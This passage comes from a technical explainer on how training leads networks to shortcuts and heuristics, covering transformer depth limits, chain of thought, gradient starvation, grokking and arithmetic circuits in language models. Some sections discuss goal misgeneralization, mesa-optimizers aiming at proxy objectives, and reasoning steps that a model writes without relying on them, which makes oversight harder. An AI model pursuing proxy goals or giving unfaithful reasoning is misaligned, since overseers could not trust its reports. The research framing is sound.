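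For many automata, even a constant depth is enough. A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes splits any automaton into elementary parts that feed into one another. An automaton is solvable if those parts are only memory cells and counters that return to zero, like the hours on a clock. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, and the number of layers needed to connect them depends on how many states the automaton has, not on $T$. The guarantee is loose because the width it allows grows exponentially or faster with the number of states. The theorem also gives no method for finding the parts.

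Shuffling five cups gives an automaton that is not solvable. Its states are the 120 possible orders of the cups, and its symbols are the shuffler's moves. Rearrangements of five objects don't reduce to counters, which is also why no general formula in roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of constant depth can track such an automaton once $T$ is large, unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, turn out to be the same. (The theorem also assumes that the width grows at most polynomially with $T$ and that each number in the network has a precision of $O(\log T)$ bits.)

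Both classes consist of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input:

- In TC⁰ the circuit has a constant number of layers, but each gate can take any number of inputs and can test whether most of them are 1.
- In NC¹ each gate takes only a few inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

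NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰. In 1986 David Barrington showed, in effect, that tracking five shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A constant-depth transformer with this precision can compute only functions in TC⁰, so if one could track the cups, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal.

Most theorists expect them to differ, but nobody has proved it. As late as November 2026, *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) described the strictness of the whole hierarchy from TC⁰ upward as an unproved conjecture. That may change. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

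### What training finds

These theorems show which solutions exist, but training may not find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata and tested them on new sequences from the same distribution. The table gives the percentage of positions where the transformer predicted the correct state, for the best of 20 training runs. An even rearrangement is one that an even number of swaps can produce.

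| Automaton | 2 layers | 7 layers | 10 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (solvable) | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Even rearrangements of four objects (solvable) | 35.4 | 90.9 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Even rearrangements of five objects (not solvable) | 23.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All rearrangements of five objects (not solvable) | 11.8 | 32.8 | 94.8 | 99.9 |

With enough layers, the networks reached over 99% accuracy on every automaton, so these results don't clearly show the boundary between solvable and non-solvable automata. Rearrangements of five objects even needed fewer layers than rearrangements of four, possibly because a larger set of states gives the network more informative labels. The impossibility result only applies when the sequence length $T$ is large compared with the depth, and 100 symbols need only about seven rounds of merging.

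The best run also makes the method look better than it usually is. With two layers, the median run on parity reached only 83%, although a single layer can represent an exact solution.

### Parity as a count and a remainder

The one-layer solution for parity has two steps. First, attention counts the 1s. For the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, equal attention to all four symbols gives their average, 3/4, and multiplying by the position, 4, gives the count, 3. Second, the feed-forward step takes the count modulo 2, the remainder after division by 2. For 3, this is 1, so the light is on.

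The second step is the fragile one because the correct answer alternates between 0 and 1 as the count rises. A standard feed-forward network is built from straight-line pieces and needs another bend for each further alternation, so it cannot continue the pattern past the counts it has learned. Liu and colleagues note that in practice it has to memorize the remainder for each count, unless the designer gives it a periodic component such as a sine wave.

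Some counts hardly ever occur in training. In a sequence of 40 symbols where 0 and 1 are equally likely, the final count of 1s is usually close to 20, and only about one sequence in 1.4 million has 35 or more. Under a covariate shift that raises the chance of a 1 to 95%, about 99% of sequences have that many.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 40-symbol sequences in which each symbol had a 50% chance of being a 1, then tested them on sequences of the same length where that chance ranged from 5% to 95% in steps of five points. Averaged over 25 training runs, the transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the chance moved away from 50%. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, maintained 100% accuracy throughout. The transformers did worse on sequences whose number of 1s was further from 20, as one would expect if they had learned a table with poorly trained entries at its ends.

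Accuracy fell further for low counts than for high ones, even though every training sequence passes through low counts near its start. The networks may have learned to expect low counts only at early positions. Randomly shifting the position codes during training made low counts much less of a problem, which fits that explanation. But the evidence that the parity networks count is all behavioural. The paper does not trace the computation inside them, and it presents counting as a hypothesis that agrees with the results.

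The transformers' accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than the 40 symbols used in training, while the LSTM's again stayed perfect. The tests covered lengths from 8 to 128, on both parity and matching nested brackets. Unfamiliar position codes explain part of the drop, since shifting the codes during training improved accuracy without fully restoring it. A random sequence of 128 symbols contains about 64 ones, a count that cannot occur in a sequence of 40.

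### Why a depth limit need not cause misalignment

Counting the 1s and taking the remainder computes parity correctly. A network with the right remainder for every count from 0 to 40 would be correct on every 40-symbol sequence, whatever the chance of a 1. So the parity networks were not misspecified at that length. Training found only part of the exact solution because mistakes on very rare counts added almost nothing to the training loss.

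Liu and colleagues say that a partly learned computational shortcut can behave like the misleading statistical shortcuts seen elsewhere in machine learning. The network computes an intermediate quantity, the count, that the automaton never uses, so its answers depend on how well the training data covered that quantity. The LSTM keeps only the current state, so an unusual count does not affect it.

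Even a real failure of this kind may be plain incompetence. An agent that should take the left door when a light is on and the right door when it is off may, on a rare input, walk skilfully to the wrong door. If its errors follow no pattern, they don't meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent's behaviour to fit some other goal.

A depth limit could produce a wrong target if the network learned a simpler rule that happened to work in training. Suppose the doors of a building swap places many times, and an agent has to use a log of the swaps to find the one that is the exit. If the exit rarely moved in the training logs, "go to where the exit started" would earn nearly full reward. An agent too shallow to follow long logs might learn that rule and walk to the wrong place once the exit moved often. This case is hypothetical, since the automata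 experiments measured accuracy and did not look for agents with substitute goals.

### Writing out the steps

Language models can get around the depth limit by writing out intermediate steps. In chain of thought, each token the model produces becomes part of the input for its next pass through the network. Writing forty tokens therefore takes forty passes in sequence, with no added layers.

For parity, the model can write the state of the light after each symbol. The next state then depends only on the last written state and the next symbol, so the network has four cases to learn instead of 41 counts. Each case makes up about a quarter of the training steps, so no change in the chance of a 1 can make any case more than about four times as common. The $C$ in the regression bounds therefore falls from over a million to about 4.

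How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it writes. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results for an input of length $n$:

- With no written steps, or only $O(\log n)$ of them, a transformer with $O(\log n)$ bits of precision stays within TC⁰.
- With a number of steps proportional to $n$, it can recognize only languages that an ordinary computer could recognize in time proportional to $n^2$.
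- With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

(The last two results assume an idealized attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions.) A short chain of thought therefore doesn't help with the five cups if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but writing down the state after each move does.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time, so comparing the classes can't by itself show that writing out steps adds power. Other proofs don't rely on that separation. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved the first unconditional limits on multi-layer language-model transformers in 2024. These limits depend on the network's width and precision. An experiment also suggests that writing adds power. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently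 Serial Problems* (2024), transformers could express the right function for three inherently serial arithmetic problems only when they wrote out steps.

The depth of one pass therefore does not usefully limit what a model can do when it reasons at length. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for the decades-old minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. The algorithm's main ideas, he reports, came entirely from OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model running at high effort. The limit still matters for whatever a model works out without writing, and a model that is able to write out a procedure may not have learned to do so.

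Recent theory suggests that writing out intermediate steps also makes the procedure easier to learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the expected error for parity that grows exponentially with input length in a single pass, but only linearly with chain of thought. Because these are upper bounds, the exponential one does not prove that single-pass networks must do badly. Linear growth is roughly what one would expect if each step had a small, fixed chance of error, since longer inputs take more steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) offers a proof that training can produce chains of thought that work on inputs longer than those seen in training.

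In practice the transfer to longer inputs is imperfect. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained language models to compute parity and to track several changing variables. The training problems had up to a fixed number of updates, and the test problems had as many as 100. Models that passed an internal "thinking state" from step to step generalized better to the longer inputs than models using chain of thought. One likely reason is that a thinking state leaves the context the same size, while a chain of thought lengthens it with every update, so the model has to search a longer text for the relevant state.

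Internal recurrence makes a model harder to oversee because people cannot simply read its steps. *PAR* (2026), which trains models to reuse the same layers in a loop, acknowledges that this is less transparent than chain of thought. Its training method ties each pass through the loop to one intermediate answer, so an observer can decode what the pass holds. This safeguard works only if the passes continue to match the answers.

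Written steps have a related weakness, because a model can produce them without relying on them. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers a scratchpad, with the correct state written after every symbol in training. This did not improve performance on longer sequences. The networks could still ignore the written states and count the 1s as before. The transformers matched the LSTM on longer sequences and on unusual proportions of 1s only when the researchers also biased attention toward recent positions, which made distant symbols harder to count. The networks could have used the step-by-step procedure shown in their training data all along.

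## Why training can favor a heuristic over a better solution

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce the training error, so a heuristic that removes the error first can keep the network from ever learning the right rule. One broad form of this is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on simpler functions among those that fit the data. Which functions are simple depends on the network, and sometimes the only difference is how large an input's numbers are.

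### Two features on different scales

Let an object's colour $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let its shape $s$ be +1 for a door and −1 for anything else. The label $y$ is +1 for a door. In training every door is red and everything else is blue, so $c = s = y$. A linear model receives the colour multiplied by 8:

$$f = w_1 \cdot 8c + w_2 \cdot s.$$

If both weights start at zero and are trained on squared error, every step adds a multiple of $(8, 1)$ to them, because the two inputs always have those relative sizes. The error reaches zero when $8w_1 + w_2 = 1$, which gives a colour weight of $w_1 = 8/65$ and a shape weight of $w_2 = 1/65$. Colour then supplies 64/65 of the output and shape 1/65. Colour contributes 64 times as much as shape because its input is 8 times larger, which makes its weight grow 8 times as fast and also multiplies that weight's effect on the output by 8.

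For a red vase, the model outputs $64/65 - 1/65 = 63/65$ and classifies it as a door. It will classify by colour whenever the two features conflict. The weights $(0, 1)$ also have zero training error and would classify the vase correctly, but training starting from zero weights doesn't reach them.

This happens only when the two features are fully redundant. If colour matches the label in nine examples out of ten and shape still matches in all of them, least squares has a single solution, $(0, 1)$, and gradient descent converges to it whatever the scale of the inputs.

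The scale still affects how long that takes. One unit of training time here is the time the model would need to shrink its error by a factor of $e$ if it had only shape. When colour is scaled up, its contribution to the output rises to about 0.77 within a tenth of a unit, and shape's contribution becomes larger only after about 1.6 units. Until then, the model gets every exception wrong. If the inputs have equal scales, shape contributes more than colour from the first step.

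### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, regardless of its predictivity. In the redundant example, both features are perfectly predictive and differ only in availability.

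The experiment used synthetic data to vary predictivity and availability independently. Each input was generated from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut feature and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The "core" feature is simply the more predictive and less available of the two, since neither defines the label exactly. Each hidden number was multiplied by an amplification factor, $\alpha_s$ or $\alpha_c$, and placed along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The input is the sum of the two resulting vectors. Raising the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

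In the main tests, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, the best possible classifier gave the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut and was right 90.7% of the time. A classifier using only the core feature would be right 90% of the time, so adding the shortcut improves accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

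Some use of the shortcut is therefore optimal, and a fair measure has to allow for that. Hermann and colleagues probed each trained model on a grid of $n = 900$ combinations of the hidden numbers and computed

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right),$$

where the model's decision $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 or 0. Reliance is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. A model's shortcut bias is its reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

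When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks with eight layers preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. At a predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) was enough to produce a bias. The linear result fits the second version of the two-feature example, because noisy features aren't fully redundant, so least squares has one best answer and scaling the features doesn't change its predictions.

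Amplifying a feature is a crude way to make it more available, and a ratio of 64 is extreme. Hermann and colleagues also tried passing the core feature through layers of a random nonlinear network, and models again preferred the feature that was easier to recover. In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. They drew a circle whose colour carried the shortcut and a square whose colour carried the core feature, then trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. When the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias toward the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle had four times the square's pixel area, the network favoured it even when it was less predictive.

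The same effect appears in more natural images. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, ResNet-18 relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird. None of these edits changed how often background and label agreed, so predictivity can't explain why the network's reliance shifted.

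### Why some features come first

Very wide networks offer a way to calculate which features training will learn first. Their weights move so little during training that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights, and a fixed table of similarities between examples, the neural tangent kernel, governs learning. The kernel splits the training labels into independent patterns $v_i$, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. For squared error, a learning rate $\eta$ and an initial output of zero, the part of pattern $i$ still unlearned at time $t$ obeys

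$$\langle v_i, y - f_t \rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i, y \rangle.$$

Training removes patterns with large eigenvalues from the error first. In the two-feature example with exceptions, the eigenvalues are about 64.6 and 0.36. The large one corresponds almost entirely to colour, while the correction in favour of shape depends on the small one and so happens later.

Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to study how a network's prediction changes when each feature becomes slightly more available. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the prediction is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ rises with its predictivity. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to $\mu = 1.28$ and $\mu = 1.04$, so by this formula the prediction becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature, the shortcut,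 once its amplification is about 24% greater than the other feature's. They prove that for linear networks the sensitivities are always equal.

The theorem is less decisive than the experiments because it assumes very little variation within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The two sensitivities also agree up to the eighth derivative and first differ in the ninth, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. Linear networks are "unbiased" only in a narrow sense, since the function that the theorem assigns to them still weights each hidden number by $a^2\mu$. With amplifications of 8 and 1 and equal predictivity, the ratio of the weights is 64 to 1, as in the two-feature example. The sensitivity measure doesn't detect this because a linear network's prediction has only one possible shape here, and changing availability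 only rescales it.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of little variation and study what survives after training has converged. They consider a linear network and data that fall into clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

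$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\bar{\sigma}^2$ the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 90% of the data and another with 10%, both centred at distance 1 from the origin. If the variance is 1, the larger cluster gets about 5.2 times the weight of the smaller. If the variance is 0.01, the ratio is only 1.09. An imbalance in the data therefore does lasting harm mainly when examples are noisy, because the network then has to trade errors on the few against errors on the many.

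Lim and colleagues also measured availability on real images, by how closely a set of labels aligned with the kernel's top patterns. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, the labels that a shortcut would assign were more available than the true labels. They found those shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's errors, so the measure explains a known shortcut but doesn't predict an unknown one. They acknowledge that learning speed is also an imperfect guide to final influence, because moving a cluster's centre further out raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight.

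### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, not squared error, and with this loss, learning one feature can slow the learning of others more directly. The gradient from an example is proportional to $1/(1 + e^m)$, where the margin $m$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. At the start, $m = 0$ and the factor is 0.5. Once colour alone has brought the margin to 5, the factor is 0.0067, and the network learns about shape from that example 75 times more slowly.

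*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

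so that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. They proved that this happens in the wide-network regime for two coupled features of unequal strength. (Their notion of strength mixes availability with predictivity, as Hermann and colleagues point out.)

A small change in the data can be enough to make a network learn a heuristic. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer network to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the crescents, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, dropout or a different optimizer.

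Colored MNIST, a well-known image test, is weaker evidence than it looks because colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. Each digit's colour matches its label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time at test. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the training label only 75% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7% at test, against 73.0% for one trained on greyscale copies, but relying on colour was a sensible way to fit the training data.

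The celebrity photographs are a clearer example, because a standard network relied on sex even though hair colour fully determines whether the label is "blond" or "dark". Only 0.85% of the training pictures show blond men. The network's accuracy was 94.6% on average but only 40.4% on blond men, its worst group.

Pezeshki and colleagues describe a network trained on a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks every best move. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but it removes the training pressure to learn chess, even though every page contains the information needed. They add that this effect, called gradient starvation, can help when the dominant feature remains predictive at test time, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker, accidental patterns.

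Cross-entropy's continued reward for larger margins, which some researchers blame for shortcuts, is at most part of the cause. Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that even a very strong penalty on large outputs only moves the decision boundary to the one squared error would produce, and a shortcut can dominate that boundary too.

### Three reasons a proxy can be cheaper

In the examples so far, training favored the heuristic because of scale, pixel area or frequency. Hubinger and colleagues give more general reasons to expect a mesa-optimizer, a model that searches internally for good plans, to aim at a proxy for the training objective.

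One reason is pre-computation, meaning that training can select useful proxies in advance and build them into the model, so the model doesn't have to rediscover them each time it acts. For example, evolution selected people for reproduction, but people care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about the toe directly takes far less computation, which frees the brain to plan.

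This is a better explanation of why a model would have proxies than of why it would lack the real objective, since the child could want descendants and also have a built-in dislike of pain. The amount of computation saved also varies with the task. A maze agent can recognize a door at a glance, so it gains little from a pre-computed proxy such as "red", whereas an objective achieved only after many steps requires much more inference. Hubinger and colleagues note that penalizing a model for slow computation might discourage internal search altogether, but that where search does arise, the penalty would favor proxies.

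Training may also favor a wrong objective because it has a shorter description length, meaning it takes less information to specify. Many wrong objectives fit the training data, so at least one is probably shorter than the right one, and a training process biased toward simplicity would tend to find it. This doesn't follow if the right objective is itself short. In English, the right objective "reach a door" is no longer than the wrong objective "reach something red", but it may take much more information to specify in a network that sees pixels.

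The evolution example is less representative of language models. Early humans could sense pain and food directly, but Hubinger and colleagues explain that nothing in their senses told them about DNA, so a desire to spread it would have required a built-in model of genetics. A language model is in nearly the opposite position, because its training text is full of descriptions of what people want. That could make the intended objective short to describe, though the argument provides no way to measure the description length of the intended objective or a proxy in a real network. Hubinger and colleagues present evolution as an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny.

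The order in which a model learns can also favor proxies. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts already do. To pursue proxies, a model must know how its actions affect them. To pursue the real objective through those proxies, it must also know how they affect the objective, but this knowledge is useless until the model knows how to affect the proxies. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect systems to become competent at proxies first and then, possibly, better aligned.

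Of the three, this argument has the best experimental support and is the most modest. It predicts that networks learn the heuristic first, but not whether they later learn the better solution. That order doesn't always hold. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on features built up in stages, where learning a simple part helps with the next, and found that the shortcut and core features developed at the same time.

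### When the general rule is the cheaper one

A preference for short descriptions can also lead training to the right solution. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that must output a path through one long, complicated maze. A general method for finding paths takes less description than a list of every turn, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a network that solves every maze after training on one. That would make the agent more capable in new mazes, but a general path-finding method works equally well whether its target is "red" or "door".

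Some networks do replace a poor solution with a general one long after their training error reaches zero. Power and colleagues called this grokking when they found it in small networks learning arithmetic-like tasks. These networks memorize their training examples within a few hundred steps, perform at chance on new ones for tens of thousands of steps, and then abruptly get them all right.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. It proposes that two mechanisms compete in the network, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The general mechanism is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. The network memorizes first, which removes nearly all the training error. Weight decay then pushes it to rely more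 on the general mechanism. In a simulation with both mechanisms built in, the general one never grew when it was made less efficient, and the delay before generalization disappeared when both were equally fast to learn.

The theory predicts a critical dataset size above which a general rule is more efficient than memorizing, because each new example makes memorizing less efficient but doesn't affect the general rule. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. Networks that had already grokked went back to memorizing when they continued training on a much smaller subset. Near the critical size, some networks improved late but only partly, to 83% test accuracy in one case.

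Unlike memorization, a heuristic such as "go to the red thing" does not need larger weights as the training set grows. If every door in training is red, the same weights can handle a million more mazes. Weight decay may even entrench the heuristic, because it penalizes squared weights. In the two-feature example, an output of 1 requires a weight of 1 on shape but only 1/8 on colour, so the penalty for the colour rule is 64 times smaller. The colour rule would also pass the usual tests for grokking, because they draw new examples from the same population as the training data.

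A network that follows colour and memorizes each blue door as an exception becomes less efficient as blue doors accumulate, and past some number the shape rule should be more efficient. This prediction extends Varma and colleagues' reasoning beyond the cases they tested.

Late generalization can also occur without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks without it, and finds that leftover reliance on irrelevant features can hold down test accuracy even after the right feature has nearly its proper weight. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the delay as a search for the right set of directions in the network's weights. Starting the network close to those directions cut the median time to generalize from 64,050 steps to 150, which suggests that the difficulty was in finding the general solution rather than keeping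 it.

Developers' choices can affect how long a model takes to generalize after it has memorized its training data, a delay known as grokking. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that for linear regression with weight decay, suitable training settings can lengthen or eliminate this delay. Model size also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between the time to memorize and the time to generalize, and its measurements predicted the broad trend across sizes but not the exact values.

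### How many exceptions it takes

Whether the right rule eventually displaces a shortcut depends heavily on how often the two disagree in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for one extreme. The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The right rule, XOR, depends on whether the first two numbers differ. The shortcut is the third number, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. A two-layer ReLU network can represent XOR with four neurons, and it learns XOR readily when the shortcut is absent.

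Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label by itself, so the training signal for XOR is weak at first. The shortcut's weight starts with an advantage of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ and grows exponentially. Once the shortcut has given most examples a large margin, they contribute little to the gradient, as in gradient starvation, and the XOR weights stall. If exceptions become rare fast enough as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when there is enough data to learn XOR without the shortcut present. Every training step uses fresh examples, so repeating a small dataset doesn't cause the failure.

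With a fixed share of exceptions, the outcome can reverse. In a simplified model of a single neuron, the shortcut's weight levels off and XOR then grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of full networks, XOR also overtakes the shortcut when exceptions are common enough, but they have no complete proof for that case.

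Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier experiments with unlimited data. Their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with it 99% of the time. Simpler shortcuts delayed this learning more. Stronger agreement made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply. With limited data, which is more realistic for a developer with a fixed dataset and budget, the delay led to worse final performance.

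The training method may also affect whether a network learns shortcuts or core features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives that computing each step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts in the long run, while the randomness of small batches favours core features. But LaBonte and Muthukumar's network was trained on batches and still failed on the exceptions, so batching does not guarantee that a network will learn the core features.

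Language models constantly meet exceptions to their simplest rules, and they do move past those rules. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, a model's predictions tracked how common each word is. Later they tracked how often a word follows the one before it, then the two before it, and so on up to four. As agreement with the longer patterns rose, agreement with the shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. The order was the same in three architectures. A model that guesses only common words always makes some errors on ordinary text, so training keeps changing it.

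In both Qiu and colleagues' experiments and LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the networks that learned the right rule kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons even after the rule had overtaken it.

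## How collections of heuristics work inside a model

A network can keep a shortcut alongside a better rule, or it can do without the better rule by combining enough rough ones. Small language models do simple arithmetic in roughly the second way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the computation to single neurons and found what they call a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and many neurons each make the answers that fit their pattern slightly more likely. They found neither a general procedure, such as the column subtraction children learn, nor a memorized table of answers.

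The researchers studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, all released between 2021 and 2024. Language models of late 2026 are far more capable. The four models also had to answer in a single pass, so the findings don't cover models that write out their working.

### Isolating the arithmetic circuit

The prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and each number was a single token. To find the parts of the network that mattered, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the output of every component. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and swapped in one stored output at a time. If a stored output made 158 much less likely, or 38 much more likely, the component it came from was important.

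The important components form a circuit, a small part of the network that performs most of the computation for a task. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position. A simple classifier trained to read the answer from the network's internal state succeeded only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

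To check the circuit, they replaced the output of everything outside it with an average over all arithmetic prompts, which removes any information about the particular sum. Let $s$ be the score the model gives the correct answer, divided by the highest score it gives any token. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{none}}},$$

where $s_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $s_{\text{none}}$ from a model with every component averaged. $F$ was 0.96 on average over the four operations and lowest, at 0.90, for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as 96% of the model's performance. That is a little generous, because $F$ tracks how high the right answer scores and not how often it comes first.

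Within the later feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

### Working through 226 − 68

Each of these neurons has a pattern that activates it and a fixed adjustment that it adds to the network's state when active. Nikankin and colleagues looked at the patterns and sorted them into types:

- Range neurons respond when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in some interval.
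- Modulo neurons respond to a remainder, for example when the first number is even.
- Pattern neurons respond to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- Identical-operand neurons respond when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, some of them raise the score of 0.
- Multi-result neurons, which they defined only for division, raise two to four unrelated answers.

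Some neurons raise the scores of likely answers directly. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often pass information to later layers.

One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, so it responds to both 226 − 68 and 300 − 140. An example with two more neurons, both hypothetical but of the types just listed, shows how such neurons could together produce one answer. One responds to results that end in 8, and the other to results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. In this example, each of the three neurons adds one point to every number that fits its pattern.

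The range neuron raises the scores of 31 numbers. Three of them, 158, 168 and 178, end in 8, and of these three only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. So 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. If the remainder neuron failed to respond, the three candidates would tie and the model could easily answer 168. The real model adds many more contributions, which vary in size.

Heuristics are much more compact than a table, which would need a separate entry for each of the 45,451 subtractions that use whole numbers from 0 to 300 and have an answer of at least zero. A single heuristic for answers from 150 to 180 covers 4,216 of them.

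Two experiments support the claim that the heuristics work together. In the first, silencing every neuron of one heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to from 95% to 66% on average, and had less effect on other sums. The model still got most of the affected sums right, partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. In the second, silencing neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given sum lowered accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

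The classification of neurons is looser than these results. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. But a neuron matched a heuristic if at least 60% of the arithmetic problems that should activate it most under that heuristic actually did, and the researchers had compiled the list of heuristics by looking at the neurons. They acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the network.

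They also compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, so the model didn't lack rules, but the neurons' combined push toward the correct answer was slightly weaker. I wouldn't rely on this difference with such small samples, but it is consistent with the three-way tie.

The bag of heuristics forms early in training. Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, first did arithmetic well at step 23,000 of 143,000. At that snapshot and every later one examined, silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Neurons that were still part of the heuristics at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at the intermediate snapshots. There was no sign of grokking, where a general solution replaces memorization late in training.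 The analysis does not show how the network worked before step 23,000, when it was still bad at arithmetic.

### A bag of heuristics or a clock

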